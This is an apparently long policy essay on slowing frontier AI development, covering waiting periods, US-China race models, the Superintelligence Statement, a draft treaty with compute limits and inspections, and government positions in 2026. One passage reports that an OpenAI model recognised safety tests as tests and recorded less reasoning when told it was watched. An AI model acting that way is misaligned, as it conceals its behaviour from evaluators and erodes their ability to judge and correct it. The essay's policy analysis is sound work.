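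### Progress stored up for later

Bostrom's warning about a sudden advance after a pause also applies to slowdowns. During a slowdown, companies might collect training data and design experiments, then use them all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute would lead to a sudden advance only if the limits end suddenly or developers evade them, and only if developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been.

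Each 14-day wait can store up only a little progress, whereas a six-month halt could store up much more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends adjustable restrictions, such as a limit that rises gradually, over a complete pause. It also warns that pausing too early may not add time to the period when time matters most, and may even shorten it.

Limiting computing power is one way to slow AI development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length had been doubling every six months, it would double every twelve. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up its own development without more computing power, so it may be least reliable in the case that waiting periods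 are meant for.

### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Supporters of a law answer that it would bind all American companies at once, though it would not bind Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If American companies had a lead of seven months and slowed to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would last 14 months.

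If the United States slowed AI development, its lead over China would probably last longer than the current gap suggests, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They train on the answers of American models and copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American companies in this way. It predicts that limits on American research would use up part of the lead, but not all of it. Holding back new models from public release would give Chinese companies less to copy. Making a company's own researchers wait to use a new model would not have this effect by itself, because the company could still sell the model to the public in the meantime.

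Even a large lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If "get further ahead first" has no end point, it can be used to argue against slowing down at any time.

### Whether the time goes to safety

Anthropic says that staff it reassigned during the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The count is weak evidence of how serious the problems were, but better security is a clear benefit even if the delay postponed dangerous AI by only a few days.

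Anthropic disclosed in September that about 6 percent of the computing power it spent on research and development had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If that share stayed the same, most of any time gained by slowing development would go to making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project would set by law how companies divide their computing power. For example, a company might have to devote at least 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Because the same experiment can often advance both safety and capabilities, the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. It could still use that research to improve its models, but so could its competitors, so it would have little reason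 to disguise capabilities research as safety research.

Companies also don't have to act on what testers find. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe.

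Outsiders cannot easily check the slowdowns either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. The blog concedes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could read records of which jobs used a new model and publish any breach of the waiting period, if the company let them.

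### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not think AI companies should shape their own regulation. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they hinder it.

The November essay partly answers this objection. It asks for binding rules and says that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone. But Anthropic's leaked bill would have given the government much weaker powers than the essay recommends, so Karpf has reason to judge the company by the laws it lobbies for. The timing is also suspicious. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days before the essay appeared, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they rose 15.9 percent that day. Tech Trenches admits that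 some of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the shares. A self-interested proposal can still be good, which is a reason to let legislators write it and somebody else enforce it.

Critics in the industry worry more about the government. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, said that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. A fixed waiting period is less open to abuse than most of Amodei's plan, because an official cannot easily use the same number of days against one disfavoured company. Officials would use much more judgement in deciding whether to extend the wait or block a model. The waiting period would burden newcomers, but only those at or near the frontier.

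Others think slowing down is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. If AI escapes control after six more generations, he calculates, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days. That assumes no progress during the waits. In the example where older models keep working, the gain over six generations is only about 34 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do, and that Anthropic should therefore stop on its own.

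Lifland supports the waiting period but doubts that a year or two of extra work would make superintelligence safe. He thinks doing so will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without falling behind.

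## Banning superintelligence until conditions are met

The international agreement that Lifland has in mind would have to specify what nobody may build and when development may resume. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried to specify both in its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories range from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama on national security.

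### What the Statement would ban

The ban would cover development as well as release, so it would also guard against harm during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A short introduction to the Statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Chatbots and specialised systems such as AlphaFold would remain legal. Hardin's press release, however, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at 60 percent of tasks would meet only the press release's definition.

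Developers can't use either definition to decide when to stop, because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Mowshowitz, who signed, interprets the ban as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. If a company estimates that chance at 3 percent for its next training run, someone still has to decide whether 3 percent is substantial.

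Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, defended the lack of detail by pointing out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The policy analyst Dean Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Ball seems right, because an inspector can see a child working in a factory, but nobody can tell what a half-trained model will become by looking at it. Still, Tegmark's comparison shows that people can reasonably agree on a goal before they have the rules.

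The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, says the Statement is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In principle it is the strong form of precaution, but it would work as a ban for now because nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe enough.

### When the ban would end

The Statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. A survey could measure their opinions, but its organisers would have to choose the experts, the question and the level of agreement that would count as consensus.

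Suppose 90 percent of experts put the risk of losing control of a proposed system at 0.1 percent, and the other 10 percent put it at 50 percent. The average estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1 percent, which is more than twice the 2 percent that Aaronson would accept, even though most people would call nine in ten a broad consensus. As well as counting experts, the organisers would therefore need a limit on the risk and a way to examine why the minority is so worried.

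The choice of experts matters too. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but many own shares that would rise if the ban ended. An independent body, such as the UN-backed scientific panel on AI, could assess the evidence and leave the decision to governments. Expert opinion today would fall far short of what is needed to end the ban. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

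Experts would also have to judge a superintelligence safe before anyone had built one, so they would rely on theory and experience with weaker systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest what might be enough: a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.

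Public buy-in sounds easier to measure. Alongside the Statement, the institute released a poll of about 2,000 US adults:

| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Developers should not build superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| Advanced AI needs robust regulation | 73% |
| The current unregulated development should continue | 5% |

Tegmark's conclusion that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is too strong, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been unsure or wanted only modest rules. The question's wording matters more than the sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points for a random sample of this size. Few people would say they want something unsafe and uncontrollable, but a question about giving up more capable AI for 20 years might get a different answer.

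Other polls are weaker evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on the politics of a ban, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as support for the 64 percent figure. That poll, from 2023, found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, but people can think so without wanting a ban.

All these polls measure reluctance to build superintelligence, but lifting the ban would require the public to be willing. They also cover only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people at risk. A fairer test might require majorities in repeated polls or referendums across every region of the world. Governments should set any such test in advance. Otherwise they could revise it when a valuable system is nearly ready, as companies have done with their own thresholds.

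### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft treaty. They would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so their treaty limits computation instead.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
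| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Scher and colleagues set it that low because training methods keep improving and too high a limit could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

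To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. The draft measures them against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. An appendix estimates how fast a cluster could complete a forbidden training run and how soon the authorities could register it.

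| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year |

The largest clusters are the most dangerous but also the easiest to find, because satellites can photograph the huge buildings and power lines they need. The last row conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries only 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit. The appendix is probably more realistic than the treaty text.

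New chips would be easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Members of the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than answering users' questions. If they could not verify how a cluster was being used, its owner would have to switch it off.

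The draft also prohibits research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help spread training across many small sites. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the ban on superintelligence cannot work without it.

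### Inspections, breaches and stages

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

The veto is a serious weakness here, because the council must approve every challenge inspection unanimously. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence services to fill the gap, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. It would be safer to copy the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the draft, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it.

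A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, demand that the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. This would also apply to countries that had never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

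The members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but no government could count on it after bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The threat of force would therefore be least effective against the two countries that matter most.

Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might get there:

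1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and start research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information every year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
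6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

They offer this as one possible path, not a prediction. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. They list the costs of the full agreement. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. In 2025 they saw no political will for the full agreement, but thought there might be some for measures that build towards it.

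The draft by Scher and colleagues concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. That assumption has since weakened. By November 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. If existing models can do that work, limiting new training is not enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people use the models for. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring would be more invasive and might be impossible. The draft would now need substantial revision before anyone could adopt it.

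### Why countries race, and when they might stop

A simple game shows why verification matters so much. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If only one races, it gains *B* = 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. If one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each country loses *L* = 200.

If *p* is 10 percent, the expected loss from disaster is 0.1 × 200 = 20. The table gives the results for one of the countries.

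| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 − 20 = −30 |
| Race | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20 |

If the rival holds back, this country should hold back too, since racing alone would leave it worse off by 10. Holding back is the better choice in this case whenever *pL* is greater than *B*, which here means whenever *p* is above 5 percent. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and joining the race at least avoids falling behind. A mutual halt and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country would benefit from changing course alone. If *p* is below 5 percent, each country races whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both stopped.

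Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the rival is racing in secret. Holding back is the better choice when

(1 − *q*)(*pL* − 10) > 10*q*.

| Risk of disaster, *p* | Hold back if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|
| 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |

Countries that consider a race to superintelligence extremely dangerous can tolerate a lot of doubt about whether their rivals are complying with a ban. If they think the danger only slightly outweighs the benefit of winning, they need very good inspections. A government that thinks the risk is 2 percent would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so inspections will not help.

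Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model in which a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. They measure the cost of that disaster, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries, if the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

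| Cost of losing control, *C* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both countries race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | A mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable |
| Above 8.9 | Each country pauses, whatever the other does |

The middle row matches the simple game. The last row is much more encouraging because it suggests that countries would stop without a treaty if they feared disaster enough. In the simple game, the disaster is 20 times as large as the prize, well above 8.9, but a country still joins a race that its rival has started.

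The two models disagree because holding back means something different in each. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and does so safely. It has an 18 percent chance of doing this against an equal rival that races, so its pause makes the world safer even if the rival ignores it. A country that obeyed a real ban would have no such chance. The simple game therefore better represents a strict ban, while the fuller model better represents a period of very careful development.

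In the fuller model, the balance of power also affects an agreement. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, a mutual pause becomes stable once *C* passes 0.8 instead of 1.6. A gap between the countries makes agreement harder, because the country that is behind would be harder to persuade. If one country would win an evenly run race 73 percent of the time, it prefers a mutual pause once *C* exceeds 0.4, but its rival prefers one only above 2.8.

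Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that experts and the public are worried, but the model depends on what national leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

### Objections to a ban

Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, less than one chip could do the work that takes 16 today (16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6), and inspectors would have to search homes instead of data centres. A single breakthrough could speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress.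 The draft therefore restricts research, but some new ideas would probably still emerge, so the limits on computation would have to keep falling. A ban of this kind would delay superintelligence, but probably not indefinitely.

One objection to a ban is that someone will cheat. Smugglers may already have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a hundred of them draw only about 70 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. Supporters reply that a serious project also needs skilled staff, any of whom might report it, and that researchers working in secret would progress more slowly. This seems plausible for projects like today's, but it is less reassuring for a small group with a new method that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues admit it is hard to predict how well their measures would work.

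**The ban would concentrate power.** Ball argued that only a global body with essentially unchecked power could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such a body would be dangerous in itself. Mowshowitz denies that these are the only two choices. Scher and colleagues add that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. But the draft gives governments lists of researchers and control over most of the world's computing power. The American and Chinese vetoes would protect the two governments from each other, but wouldn't protect a scientist in Beijing whom the police accused of forbidden research, or a small country with no seat on the council.

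A ban would deny people the benefits of superintelligence, though they would keep today's models and could still develop specialised systems. Bostrom would point to the people who would die during the ban. If 2.5 percent of people die each year, as in the earlier example, about 40 percent of those now alive would die during a 20-year halt. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who believes that superintelligence would save everyone it did not kill, should prefer launching now with a 10 percent risk of extinction to launching in 20 years with no risk. The case for a long ban is much stronger if future generations count, if the immediate risk is well above 10 percent, or if ordinary medicine could prevent many of those deaths.

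**The ban would never end.** A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but waiting for proof worried him because he could not see how the necessary research would continue. The draft allows safety research on existing models. But its duration is unlimited, and since both the United States and China must agree to loosen it, either could keep it in place after the danger had passed. Governments could make the ban expire after, say, ten years unless they renewed it. This would prevent it from continuing by default, but would put the burden of proof back on those who fear the technology.

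### Where governments stand in late 2026

No major power supports a ban. President Trump has renamed AI in general "super intelligence", which makes the discussion in the United States harder to follow. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. At a summit in China in November, he also said that "we have to be careful" with it. The US Treasury secretary said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement would not limit what anyone builds, and neither government put it in a written statement after the talks.

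In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would go further than the Statement. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The newspaper gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

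The bill's definition of superintelligence is also very broad. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes models already on sale. Since the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, a court might have to decide whether products that millions of people use every day are legal.

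A British bill avoids this problem because it defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill would ban AI able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills of this type rarely become law without government support.

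Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of countries. He reasons that no state benefits if anyone creates something that nobody can control. He assumes that governments already see the danger as greater than the potential gain. British law could not stop an American or Chinese company from building it abroad, so a national ban would matter mainly as an example to others.

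China has not endorsed a halt either. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xi has said that AI will always remain under human control, which could be a promise to regulate it or confidence that nothing will go wrong.

Smaller countries have gone somewhat further. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. It also reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre wants an immediate halt to recursive self-improvement.

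The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on verifiable limits with robust enforcement. A red line forbids a particular act or ability, such as an AI copying itself to other computers without permission. Countries might accept such a limit more readily than a ban on superintelligence, because they could obey it and still compete. But the call leaves the choice of limits to governments, and they have not agreed on any with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

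The political scientist Robert Trager sees little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI. He recommends starting with an international body that would set standards for AI, modelled on the boards that do so for global finance (Trager, 2026, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an article in Foreign Affairs).
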